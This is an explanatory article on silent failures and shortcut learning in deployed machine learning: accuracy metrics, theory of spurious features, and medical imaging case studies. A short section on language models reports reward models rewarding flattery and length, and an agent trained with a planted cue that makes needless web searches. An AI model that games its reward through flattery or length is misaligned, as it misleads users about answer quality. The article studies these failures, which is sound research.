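# How Undetected Shortcuts and Failures in Deployed Machine Learning Systems Cause Harm

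## What a silent failure is and how a model's accuracy is measured

A machine learning model is software that turns an input, such as a patient's record or a photograph, into a prediction. A model is deployed when organizations such as hospitals, police forces, shops, welfare offices and carmakers use it on real cases, where a wrong prediction can lead to a missed diagnosis, a wrongful arrest or a crash. Many of these errors come without warning. In a silent failure, a model's outputs look normal but are wrong for their purpose, either from the start or after a time. One common cause is a shortcut, a decision rule that works on the training and test data but relies on a clue that does not hold where people use the model.

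Failures can be silent because of how developers make a model. In an ordinary program, a programmer writes the rule, such as a line that prints a fever warning whenever a temperature passes 38 °C, and a colleague can read that line and dispute it. Nobody writes the rule in a machine learning model. The final draft of guidance on machine learning in medical devices from ISO, the international standards body, defines machine learning as learning from input data instead of strictly following specific instructions (ISO, 2026). Developers gather past cases whose answers they know, such as the records of patients who did or did not fall ill, and call those answers labels. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs closely match the labels, a process called training. The developers keep some cases, called test data, out of training and score the finished model on them.

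*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes any trained model as a decision rule that links inputs to outputs. The rule is stored as numbers, often millions of them, so a person cannot simply read it. The model's output is often a probability, so somebody has to choose the threshold above which it counts as a "yes".

An ordinary program reports an error when it reaches a condition that it cannot process or that a programmer has ruled out, such as a missing file or a division by zero. A model that receives a well-formed input returns a number, even if the number is wrong. If a model predicts a 3% risk for a patient who is about to collapse, the software reports no error because 3% is a valid output. The software could detect the mistake only by comparing the prediction with the right answer, and the hospital uses the model because it does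 not have that answer.

Software testers call a source of right answers a test oracle. Ordinary programs can also return wrong results silently, but a tester can usually write down the correct result. In machine learning the data take over that role, as Seca (2021) explains in *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning*, and the data do not always represent the problem correctly. A learning algorithm can therefore be free of bugs and still produce a model that does the wrong thing. The larger difficulty seems to be that no written specification covers every case a model might meet. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) attributes much of the difficulty to randomness, since some models give different outputs for the same input, but a model that always gave the same answer would still lack a complete specification.

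Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) write in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* that these systems fail by making wrong decisions, without crashing. The software around a model can fail in the same way. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in services that run language models, describes servers that return the standard success code and pass every health check after dropping part of a conversation or swapping in a cheaper model. According to the catalogue, silent failures rarely appear in engineers' issue trackers because most organisations cannot detect them. A low count of recorded failures is therefore weak evidence that failures are rare.

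Monitoring a quality score reveals a fault only if the fault changes the score. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) cites a case in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five successive checks while the variety of the system's outputs fell by a factor of 6.5.

### From a fault to a harmed person

A silent failure hurts someone through a sequence of events. Take a model that helps a hospital decide which patients need urgent care:

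1. The model contains a faulty rule, or a faulty input reaches it.
2. The model passes its test, because the test cases share the fault or because nobody tested for it.
3. The model gives a wrong output for a real patient.
4. A person, or another program, acts on that output. A doctor sends the patient home.
5. The patient suffers an injury or a loss.
6. Nobody connects the injury with the model, so the fault remains in place for the next patient.

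Safety engineers have long described chains like this one, but their terms vary. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows a software standard in which an error, such as a human mistake, appears in the software as a fault, which can produce a failure. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, starts from an older scheme in which the fault comes first and leads to an erroneous state. The two schemes put "fault" and "error" in opposite order, so readers of safety documents have to check which one applies.

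In Burton's version, a trained model can carry an insufficiency for a long time without consequence, until a particular kind of input exposes it. The wrong output becomes a safety failure only if nothing downstream compensates for it. Later software might, for example, suppress outputs for unfamiliar inputs or check whether outputs are plausible. Burton would therefore have engineers control risk by removing the causes of faults or by stopping the faults from spreading.

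A break at any step can prevent harm. Better data can keep the model from learning the faulty rule, and a test on another hospital's patients can expose the rule before release. A plausibility check can block the output. A doctor who examines the patient can disregard the output, and prompt treatment can still prevent injury after a bad decision. Tracing an injury back to the model comes too late to prevent that injury, but it can protect later patients.

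*A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (Wong and Pawlicki, 2025) traces this idea to Heinrich's domino model of the 1930s, in which removing one domino stops the fall. James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model of 1990 replaced the dominoes with imperfect barriers, like slices of cheese whose holes open, close and shift, and an accident happens when the holes line up.

Wong and Pawlicki give two reasons to doubt that adding more slices would solve the problem. First, when a backup barrier catches an error, people rarely notice that the main barrier missed it, so the main barrier can get worse without anyone knowing. For example, a doctor who overrides a bad prediction without reporting it protects that patient but leaves the fault uncorrected. Second, barriers can fail together from a common cause. Testing twice on records from one hospital gives little more protection than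 testing once if the misleading clue is in all of that hospital's records.

A deeper objection comes from Nancy Leveson's accident model, which treats safety as a property of how parts interact. In this model, an accident can happen even when no single part has failed. For example, a model might rank patients as its developers intended, while staff on a busy ward read the ranking as a list of who can safely wait. The six steps are still useful, as long as they aren't taken to mean that each accident has one broken part.

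### Four sources of fault

A shortcut is one source of faults. Geirhos and colleagues describe a model that recognises cows well until somebody tests it on pictures of cows away from grassland. The cow's shape is a core feature, which is relevant to the answer wherever people use the model. The grass is a spurious feature because it accompanied the answer only in the photographs the developers had collected.

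Developers can also train a model on the wrong target. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes a hypothetical engineer who wants to predict which job candidates are suitable and trains a model on the scores human assessors gave past candidates. The scores are a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for what one wants to predict. The model learns to predict the assessors' opinions, including any prejudice in them.

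A model can work well at release and fail later because the world has changed. In another of Suresh and Guttag's examples, data that represented the people of Boston thirty years ago probably do not represent the city's people today. A difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is used on is called distribution shift.

The remaining source is an ordinary error in software or a data feed. In *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide to engineering practice at Google, Zinkevich warns of a data table that has stopped updating. The model keeps using the stale entries, and its predictions get worse so gradually that the table can be months out of date before anyone checks it.

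These sources can overlap in one system, and they can look alike from outside. A failed processing job, a corrupted feed and a seasonal trend all appear as changes in the statistics of the data, and Leest and colleagues point out that a team cannot tell from the origin or size of such a change whether to intervene. But different sources need different remedies. In Suresh and Guttag's story, a colleague's smile detector misses too many women's smiles, and she fixes it by collecting more pictures of women. The engineer with the hiring model tries the same approach, but collecting more records of female candidates doesn't help because the new records contain the same flawed scores. Reading the code might reveal a dead table but not a reliance on grass, which does not appear in the code.

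### Measuring accuracy

Suppose a hospital runs a model on 1,000 patients, of whom 50 are ill. The model flags 30 of the ill patients and 95 of the healthy ones.

| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 95 | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags, here 30 of 50, or 60%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who are true cases, here 30 of 125, or 24%. About three in four alarms are therefore false, even though specificity is 90%.

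People easily mix these figures up. Sensitivity starts from patients whose illness is already established, while a doctor looking at an alarm knows only that the model has raised it. For that doctor the PPV is the useful number, and it depends heavily on how common the illness is. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, give the formula, in which prevalence means the share of patients who are ill:

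$$\text{PPV}=\frac{\text{sensitivity}\times\text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity}\times\text{prevalence}+(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\text{prevalence})}$$

With a prevalence of 5%, this gives 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.095), the 24% in the example. The same sensitivity and specificity give a PPV of 60% on a ward where 20% of patients are ill, and under 6% in a population where 1% are ill. Monaghan and colleagues treat sensitivity and specificity as stable across populations, but note that features of the population can affect them in practice. This caveat is especially important for a model that relies on a shortcut, because both figures can fall sharply when the misleading clue is absent.

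Moving the threshold also trades sensitivity off against specificity. In Monaghan and colleagues' example of a prostate cancer test, lowering the threshold raised sensitivity from 72% to 98% but reduced specificity from 57% to 16%. A buyer therefore learns very little when a developer reports only a high sensitivity.

The most familiar measure is plain accuracy, the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly. Here the model is right about 30 ill and 855 healthy patients out of 1,000, so its accuracy is 88.5%. A model that flags nobody would be right about all 950 healthy patients and wrong about all 50 ill ones. Its accuracy would be 95%, higher than the real model's, even though it finds no ill patients. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) note in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that the rarer the illness, the easier it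 is to get a high accuracy this way.

AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the model ranks a random true case above a random non-case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The hospital's 50 ill and 950 healthy patients make 47,500 pairs. If the model gave only a flag or no flag, it would rank the ill patient higher in 25,650 pairs and tie in 19,950. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.75. If the model gives finer risk scores, the same sensitivity and specificity could go with an AUROC anywhere between 0.54 and 0.96, depending on how it orders patients within the flagged and unflagged groups. An AUROC also does not show how a model performs at the threshold a hospital uses.

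A model is well calibrated if the risks it predicts match how often the event happens. If it gives 100 patients a risk of 20%, about 20 of them should turn out to be ill. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. When Van Calster and colleagues examined a model for ovarian tumours on 894 women, it had an AUROC of 0.91, yet there were 23% more cancers than it predicted. A model that gave every patient in the example a 5% risk would be right on average, but its AUROC would be 0.5 because it would not rank the patients at all.

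Van Calster and colleagues also consider dividing all of a model's risks by 100, which would change neither the order of patients nor the AUROC. If a software error did this to the hospital's model, and the hospital flagged patients whose risk was 10% or more, the model would flag nobody, because no risk could exceed 1%. Sensitivity would fall from 60% to zero, while accuracy would rise from 88.5% to 95%. A team that watched only accuracy and AUROC would see no decline, but a calibration check would let them find the error.

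None of these measures accounts for how bad each kind of mistake is. A threshold of 10% implies that the hospital accepts up to nine false alarms for each true case found. Van Calster and colleagues recommend a measure called net benefit, which at this threshold subtracts one-ninth of a true case for each false alarm. The 95 false alarms therefore subtract about 10.6 from the 30 cases found, which leaves a net benefit of about 19 cases per 1,000 patients. Flagging nobody scores zero, and flagging everybody scores about minus 56. The real model therefore scores higher than the one that flags nobody, even though it is less accurate.

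van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) showed that a prediction model can rank patients well or be well calibrated after release and still worsen their outcomes through the treatment decisions it leads to. Calculating any figure in the table also requires knowing which patients were ill. Developers know this for their test data, but a hospital using the model may learn it weeks after the prediction, and may never learn it for a patient who went home and didn't come back.

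## How a model comes to rely on a shortcut

Training aims to lower the model's average error on the training cases. The algorithm calculates whether raising or lowering each number inside the model would reduce that average, changes all the numbers slightly and repeats. Any part of the input that helps to predict the label therefore gains influence over the output. Because the average does not measure why a clue works, a quirk of the hospital's equipment is as good a clue as a sign of disease in the lungs if both reduce the error equally.

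Geirhos and colleagues showed this by training a small neural network (a model built from layers of adjustable weights) to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. At least three rules fit these pictures: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller. Nothing in the pictures indicated that shape was the intended rule. The network learned location, and it did no better than guessing once stars and moons could appear in any corner.

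The rule a network learns depends on its design, its data, how developers measure its error and the algorithm that adjusts it. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, could not have learned the location shortcut. With the usual measure of error in classification, a network tends to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, and the usual training algorithm tends to produce simple rules. Geirhos and colleagues add that larger datasets rarely remove shortcuts, because they contain the same misleading patterns.

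### A worked example with two hospitals

Suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 chest scans. The first treats sicker patients, and 800 of its scans show the disease, compared with only 100 of the second hospital's. Every scan from the first hospital has a small metal marker in the corner.

A rule that ignores the lungs and calls every marked scan ill and every unmarked scan healthy correctly classifies 800 scans from the first hospital and 900 from the second, for an accuracy of 85%. Its sensitivity is 89% (800 of 900) and its specificity is 82% (900 of 1,100). For a rule that answers only yes or no, AUROC is the mean of sensitivity and specificity, here about 0.85.

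Now take a rule that looks for signs in the lungs and is right about 80% of ill patients and 80% of healthy ones. Its accuracy is 80%, so the marker rule beats it. Combining the two clues doesn't help either. At the first hospital, calling everyone ill is right 80% of the time, which is no worse than going by the lungs. At the second, calling everyone healthy is right 90% of the time, which is better. No combination gets above 85%. (Training normally scores predicted probabilities, not yes-or-no answers, and on that score the lung signs would earn some weight. A real model would probably end up with a mixture.)

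A third hospital then adopts the model. It uses no markers, and 100 of its 1,000 patients are ill.

| Rule | Accuracy, first two hospitals | Accuracy, third hospital | Ill patients found, third hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker only | 85% | 90% | 0 of 100 |
| Lungs only | 80% | 80% | 80 of 100 |

The marker rule misses every case, yet its accuracy has gone up. Its AUROC is 0.5 there and within each of the first two hospitals, so scoring the rule separately at those two hospitals would have exposed it before release.

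### Why a model uses a clue it does not need

In that example the lung signs are imperfect, so the marker adds real information about the training cases. But a model can learn to rely on a spurious feature even when the core feature is perfect. Earlier explanations had assumed either that the core feature was incomplete or that the spurious feature was simpler to learn. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studied tasks where neither assumption holds: the core feature always gives the right answer through a simple rule, and the spurious feature is sometimes wrong. It still found two ways in which training makes a model use the spurious feature.

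One comes from the first steps of training. Take pictures of cows (labelled +1) and camels (labelled −1). The animal's shape always matches the label. The background, grass (+1) or sand (−1), matches it with probability $p$. The model multiplies each clue by a weight and adds the results, and both weights start at zero. At that point every picture has the same error, so the first step moves each weight in proportion to how well its clue agrees with the label on average. For shape that agreement is 1. For the background it is

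$$p-(1-p)=2p-1.$$

If 90% of the animals stand on their usual ground, the background's weight moves 0.8 for every 1 that the shape's weight moves.

Further training corrects this extremely slowly, because as the model's errors on the training pictures shrink, so do the adjustments to its weights. In this small case, the background's weight settles near $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, about 1.1 when $p$ is 0.9, while the shape's weight keeps growing, but only with the logarithm of the training time $t$. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that in such tasks the background's influence relative to the shape's falls in proportion to $1/\ln t$, and that it falls more slowly the better the background predicts the label. Halving this relative influence requires squaring the training time, for example from 1,000 units to a million. The remaining background weight may do no harm on a clear picture, but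 it can change the answer when the animal is hard to make out or the background is more vivid than any in training.

The other mechanism would operate even if training never stopped. A model of this simple kind, trained long enough, approaches the smallest weights that put every training case on the right side of the dividing line by a fixed margin. Nagarajan and colleagues observed, on handwritten digits and on photographs, that more training cases demand larger weights. They don't prove why, but suspect that bigger datasets contain more odd cases. Sorting every animal by shape therefore takes large weights. It is cheaper to let the background sort the majority and to use shape for the few cows on sand and camels on grass. If $W_{\text{all}}$ is the size of the weights needed to sort every case by shape, and $W_{\text{min}}$ the size needed for the exceptions alone, the weight on the background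 is at least

$$1-2\sqrt{W_{\text{min}}/W_{\text{all}}}.$$

With a ratio of 1 to 100, the weight on the background is 0.8. Reversing the background shifts a picture by twice this weight, or 1.6. The closest training pictures are only 1 away from the dividing line, so they end up on the wrong side.

The proofs cover only these simple models, so Nagarajan and colleagues also tested neural networks. They built a set of images in which an added cue agreed with the label in one half and disagreed in the other, then copied the agreeing half until it outnumbered the other by ten to one. The networks became more dependent on the cue, and the second mechanism can't explain this because copies add no new cases to separate. For the simple models, they also prove that the reliance disappears without either kind of imbalance. Clearer scans alone may therefore not remove a shortcut, because the share of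 training cases that contradict the cue also matters.

### The cost of a shortcut in use

Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, give an equation that separates the cost of a shortcut from the rest of a model's error. Let $y$ be the right answer and $h(z)$ the prediction for an input $z$ with a core and a spurious part. Let $\bar h(z_{\text{core}})$ be the prediction averaged over the spurious feature, for cases with the same core feature. Across the cases a model meets in deployment,

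$$\mathbb{E}\big[(h(z)-y)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar h(z_{\text{core}})-y)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(h(z)-\bar h(z_{\text{core}}))^2\big].$$

The left side is the average squared error. The first term on the right is the error of the averaged predictor, and the second is the variation in the output that the spurious feature causes.

The equation requires that, in deployment, the spurious feature provide no further information about the answer once the core feature is known. Given the core feature, the variation it causes in the predictions is then uncorrelated with the correct answers, so the cross term from squaring averages to zero. If the spurious feature still adds information in deployment, the cross term may not average to zero, and removing the model's reliance on the feature might even increase the error.

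Suppose a hospital puts the marker on half its scans at random, and 10% of its patients are ill. A model that learned only the marker predicts a risk of 0.8 with it and 0.1 without it, for an average of 0.45. The averaged predictor's error is 0.2125 and the variation adds 0.1225, so the variation accounts for more than a third of the total error of 0.335. At the hospital with no markers, the output is always 0.1. The variation is then zero and the total error falls to 0.09, although the model cannot tell one patient from another. The second term, the variation, therefore measures the damage from a clue that varies and misleads, but not the damage from having learned nothing else.

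Tanaka and colleagues tested the idea on a task where they could be certain that the right answer stayed the same. Their model predicts which of two search algorithms will do better on a mathematical problem. Both algorithms use only the order of the values they find, so stretching the scale without changing the order cannot affect which one wins. Yet the model's $R^2$, a score on which 1 is perfect, fell from 0.85 on the original problems to 0.23 on the stretched ones. A model restricted to inputs that stretching does not change scored 0.45 on both. The full model also had those inputs, but it did worse than the restricted model on the stretched problems. The comparison covered only 24 families of problems, so it might not hold for others.

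Doubling the number of ordinary training problems made little difference to the score on stretched problems, which stayed at 0.27 or below. Adding stretched copies to the training set raised that score to 0.58 but lowered the score on the original problems from 0.85 to 0.75. A team that looked only at the original test would have picked the model that relied more on the shortcut.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

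An early case in medicine closely resembles the two-hospital example. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels showed pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. The researchers trained a model on the NIH and Mount Sinai images together and kept the Indiana images for external validation, which tests a model on data from a site not used to build it.

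The network's AUROC was 0.931 on new patients from the two training sites and 0.815 in Indiana. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without looking at the images, gave 0.861 on the combined test set. The network scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. Networks trained at each site alone scored 0.802 and 0.750 there, so pooling the data had hardly improved the detection of pneumonia within either site. The 0.931 came largely from comparing patients across hospitals, most of whom can be ranked correctly by recognising the hospital.

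A neural network trained by Zech and colleagues identified the hospital that produced each image for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One strong clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would not have hidden the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Differences in scanning or image compression may explain this.

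To test whether networks exploit such clues, researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of two sites, that differed only in where the ill patients came from.

| Share ill, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC, training sites | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the higher the network scored on images from the hospitals where it was trained. Making pneumonia more common at NIH than at the other site had a similar effect. This is strong evidence that the shortcut inflated the internal scores and made the network look better than it was. The evidence that it also made the networks worse at other hospitals is weaker, since Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the margins of error for its three scores overlap. The original pooled network scored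 higher in Indiana than the networks trained at one site (0.725 and 0.756), though those margins also overlap.

Part of the gap between the hospitals may also have come from labelling. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's images counted a case as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. The study simulated a screening task on old images, so no patient's care depended on it.

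### COVID-19 detectors

In 2020 many teams built models to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Several took all their positive images from one collection and all their negative images from another. In the two-hospital example, all of the first hospital's patients would be ill and none of the second's, so the marker would match the diagnosis in every training image.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks to detect COVID-19 in X-rays. The 408 positive images came from a repository compiled from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative images came from an NIH repository. The networks did well on held-out images from these repositories but lost half their predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues had expected networks trained on the Spanish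 images to be less likely to rely on shortcuts, because the positives and negatives came from one region. Those networks also did well on held-out images from their own dataset and badly on images from other sources. Simpler models had the same gap, and it remained when only patients whose X-rays showed visible signs of the disease counted as positive.

They then swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. This multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the negative X-ray and divided them by about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture, where they tended to be in the positive collection, multiplied the odds by about 700. Each edit involved only one image or a pair, so the results show that a marker can outweigh everything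 else in an X-ray, but not how often it does.

The collections also differed in signs of the disease, such as cloudiness of the lungs, and the networks may have used some of these. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of COVID-19. They reason partly that clues such as a patient's sex can also work at a new hospital, so even the performance that remains there may not come from the lungs. The inference is reasonable, but they did not measure the share directly.

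These models probably did not harm anyone. DeGrave, a doctoral student at the Allen School, the University of Washington's computer science school, told the school that "clinical use of these models is rare or nonexistent". This was an assumption, since complete records of deployment did not exist. He reasoned that doctors mostly diagnosed COVID-19 with laboratory tests and that hospitals feared liability. At least one of the models, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, but it is unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

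The harm was clearer in research, where a review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable imaging models. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) names shortcut learning as a major reason. Careful data collection can help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) found that image sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain other shortcuts.

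### Language models and agents

Language models also learn shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe how BERT, an early language model, picked the right argument in a test more often than chance by relying on words such as "not". With newer training methods, the same problem affects how chatbots learn to behave.

Developers commonly show people two answers to the same question and record which one they prefer. They train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, argue that reward models pick up length, an agreeable tone and flattery as shortcuts. The usual formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

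$$P(\text{A preferred to B})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose people choose the longer of two answers 70% of the time, perhaps because longer answers often contain more useful detail. A reward model that scores all answers equally has an average log loss of 0.69. Adding one point to the longer answer's score, regardless of content, cuts the loss to 0.61. But this bonus favors the worse answer whenever the shorter one is better.

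A reward model's shortcut spreads further than a diagnostic model's, because the chatbot trained on its scores learns to produce whatever the shortcut rewards. In a related case, a chatbot was trained partly on its users' approval, and the training target itself was at fault. Ye and colleagues added a penalty for scores that rise and fall with known shortcuts, and their reward models became more accurate on unfamiliar data, but this method requires the developer to identify the shortcuts first.

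Shortcuts can also affect the steps a model takes to reach an answer. An agent is a language model that can use tools such as web search or a program that runs code. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained one on 500 factual questions, which benefit from a search, and 500 mathematics problems, which benefit from running code. During training, they added an irrelevant piece of text, such as a line resembling a web-index label, to every factual question. They then tested the agent on mathematics problems with the same text added. On a set of school-level problems, the share of searches rose from 0.9% without the label to 40.1% with it. The label had little effect on an agent trained without it.

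The shortcut did not form in every condition. Adding text suggestive of programming to the mathematics problems in training did little to make the agent run code on factual questions. Yang and colleagues point out that the agent improved at the factual questions during training but hardly at all at the mathematics, and suggest that an agent associates a false clue with a tool only if it has learned to use that tool well. If so, more capable agents could be more prone to such shortcuts. The strength of the association mattered too. With another cue, an instruction about how to format the answer, the shortcut appeared when at least 80% of the training questions carrying the cue were factual, and largely vanished at 70%. Under Nagarajan and colleagues' theory, one would expect a gradual decline instead of a threshold, but the theory describes much simpler models.

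Yang and colleagues ran each condition only once, on a fairly small, 7-billion-parameter model with artificial cues, so there is little reason to trust the exact threshold. The experiment shows that a common way of training agents can create this fault, but it doesn't measure how often the fault occurs in the agents people use. Nearly all the stray searches disappeared when the researchers penalized each tool call that a second language model judged unnecessary. Without that penalty, the problem was hard to detect from the agent's answers, because the agent got 84.4% of the school-level problems right without the web-index label and 83.0% with it.

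## Why tests before release miss shortcuts

Developers usually pick their test cases at random from the same collection as the training cases. If 90% of the cows in the collection stand on grass, about 90% of the cows in the test set do too, so relying on grass raises a model's score in testing as well as in training. Developers also use cases held out in the same way to choose among candidate models. As Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, the scores then stay inflated both when developers choose a model and when they do the final evaluation.

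Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) measured the effect in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*. They trained two classifiers to tell recordings of liquid from recordings of four other sounds. In one training set, a woman was speaking in the liquid clips and in no others. The other training set had no women's speech. Each score below is the average of the share of liquid clips recognised and the share of other clips correctly rejected, so guessing gives 0.5.

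| Training clips of liquid | Score, test clips with speech | Score, test clips without speech |
|---|---|---|
| With speech | 0.847 | 0.579 |
| Without speech | 0.829 | 0.829 |

A developer who had only clips with speech would probably choose the first classifier, although its lead is well within the margin of error. On clips without speech, that classifier does little better than guessing. The drop was smaller for three other pairs of sounds, and a classifier trained on clips of dogs with clocks in the background showed no sign of a shortcut.

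### Equal scores, different behaviour

If a shortcut raises the test score, as the marker did in the two-hospital example, most models trained on those data will probably use it. But often several rules score equally well, and which one a model learns depends on chance. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified when the same design and the same data can produce many models that do equally well on held-out cases. The test cannot distinguish between these models, even if they behave very differently elsewhere.

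D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic. Let $I$ be the number of infected people, $S$ the number still susceptible, $N$ the population, $\beta$ the rate of transmission and $D$ the number of days a person stays infectious. Then

$$\frac{dI}{dt}=\left(\beta\frac{S}{N}-\frac{1}{D}\right)I.$$

Early in an epidemic, almost everyone is susceptible, so infections grow at the rate $\beta-1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the number of days a person is infectious. Early case counts can only be used to estimate that difference. If it is 0.2 per day, a transmission rate of 1.2 with one infectious day fits the counts, and so does a rate of 0.25 with twenty infectious days. About 1.5% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair of values, compared with about 48% with the second. Testing on more early data would not show which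 forecast is right.

The same thing happens in medical models. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that looks for diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, varying only the random starting values for the last stage of training. The copies' AUROCs varied more on a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test, and the smaller number of images (287 against 3,712) does not easily explain the difference. Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly differed on the new one. A similar experiment with skin conditions gave weaker evidence. Accuracy varied more between copies within some skin types than overall, but the variation was hard to attribute to chance for only one of the four types tested.

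Reliance on a shortcut can vary in the same way. In another experiment, D'Amour and colleagues had 100 models built on BERT judge how similar two sentences were, such as "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking". For each model, they calculated the correlation between how strongly it linked occupations with women and the actual share of women in those occupations. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models and was only weakly related to their accuracy. A developer could therefore have picked a model that relied less on the stereotype with little or no loss of accuracy on the standard test, but only by testing for the stereotype separately.

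D'Amour and colleagues call such targeted checks stress tests, and conclude that a result applies only to the trained copy that was tested, not to other models of the same design. If so, a company that retrains its model, even with the same code and data, needs to run the stress tests again.

### Averages that hide a subgroup

A model can do badly for a group of patients without much effect on its average test score. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term hidden stratification for data that contain such groups but don't label them. Its main example is a model that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube called a chest drain, and 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had one.

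The model's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Its PPV was 0.90 with a drain and 0.60 without. Patients without a drain are the ones who need the diagnosis, because an untreated collapsed lung can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless. A hospital that bought the model because of its overall AUROC would be relying largely on the model's ability to detect collapsed lungs that doctors had already diagnosed. The study used stored images and reported no injuries to patients.

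A model can also fail on a small subgroup with little effect on its average score. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a model that detected 98.1% of 643 hip fractures but only 90% of the 38 that were hard to see. If it had missed all 38, it would still have detected about 93% of the total.

"Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging" tests three ways of finding groups of cases on which a model performs differently. In the first, a specialist lists the important subgroups in advance and labels the test cases accordingly, which is slow and misses any group the specialist did not think of. In the second, a specialist looks for a pattern in the model's mistakes. This is how a radiologist noticed that the collapsed lungs a model missed often had no chest drain, but the method can overlook a rare group. In the third, software clusters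 the cases by the model's internal representation of them and compares error rates between clusters. For collapsed lungs, drains were present in 84% of cases in the low-error cluster and 17% in the high-error one, so a person comparing the clusters would probably have spotted the difference. On a set of bone and joint X-rays, the same software failed to separate images with metal implants from the rest, although the model did much better on the images with implants.

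### A search for patients on whom better models do worse

When researchers trained many models on data from one source and tested them on data from another, the models that did best on the first source usually did best on the second too. This gave researchers some reason to think shortcuts were rarely a serious problem. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that this pattern can come from averaging over very different cases.

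Their method, OODSelect, starts with hundreds or thousands of models trained on the first source. It records each model's accuracy there and whether the model is right about each case from the second source. It then searches for a set of $S$ cases on which the ranking of the models reverses. Each case $j$ gets a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1, and the software adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\text{corr}(a,\,a^{s})+\lambda\Big(S-\sum_j s_j\Big)^2,$$

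where $a$ lists the models' accuracies on the first source and $a^{s}$ their accuracies on the weighted cases from the second. The first term rewards a negative correlation between the two, and the second keeps the set close to the chosen size.

Across models, the correlation between performance in earlier tests and performance on chest X-rays from a source not used in training was 0.86 for all 71,433 images. For a subset of 55,000, about three-quarters of the images, it was −0.60, so models that had done better in the earlier tests tended to do worse. The effect was smallest in a dataset where models trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons had to recognise sketches. There, the reversal covered only 6% of the images.

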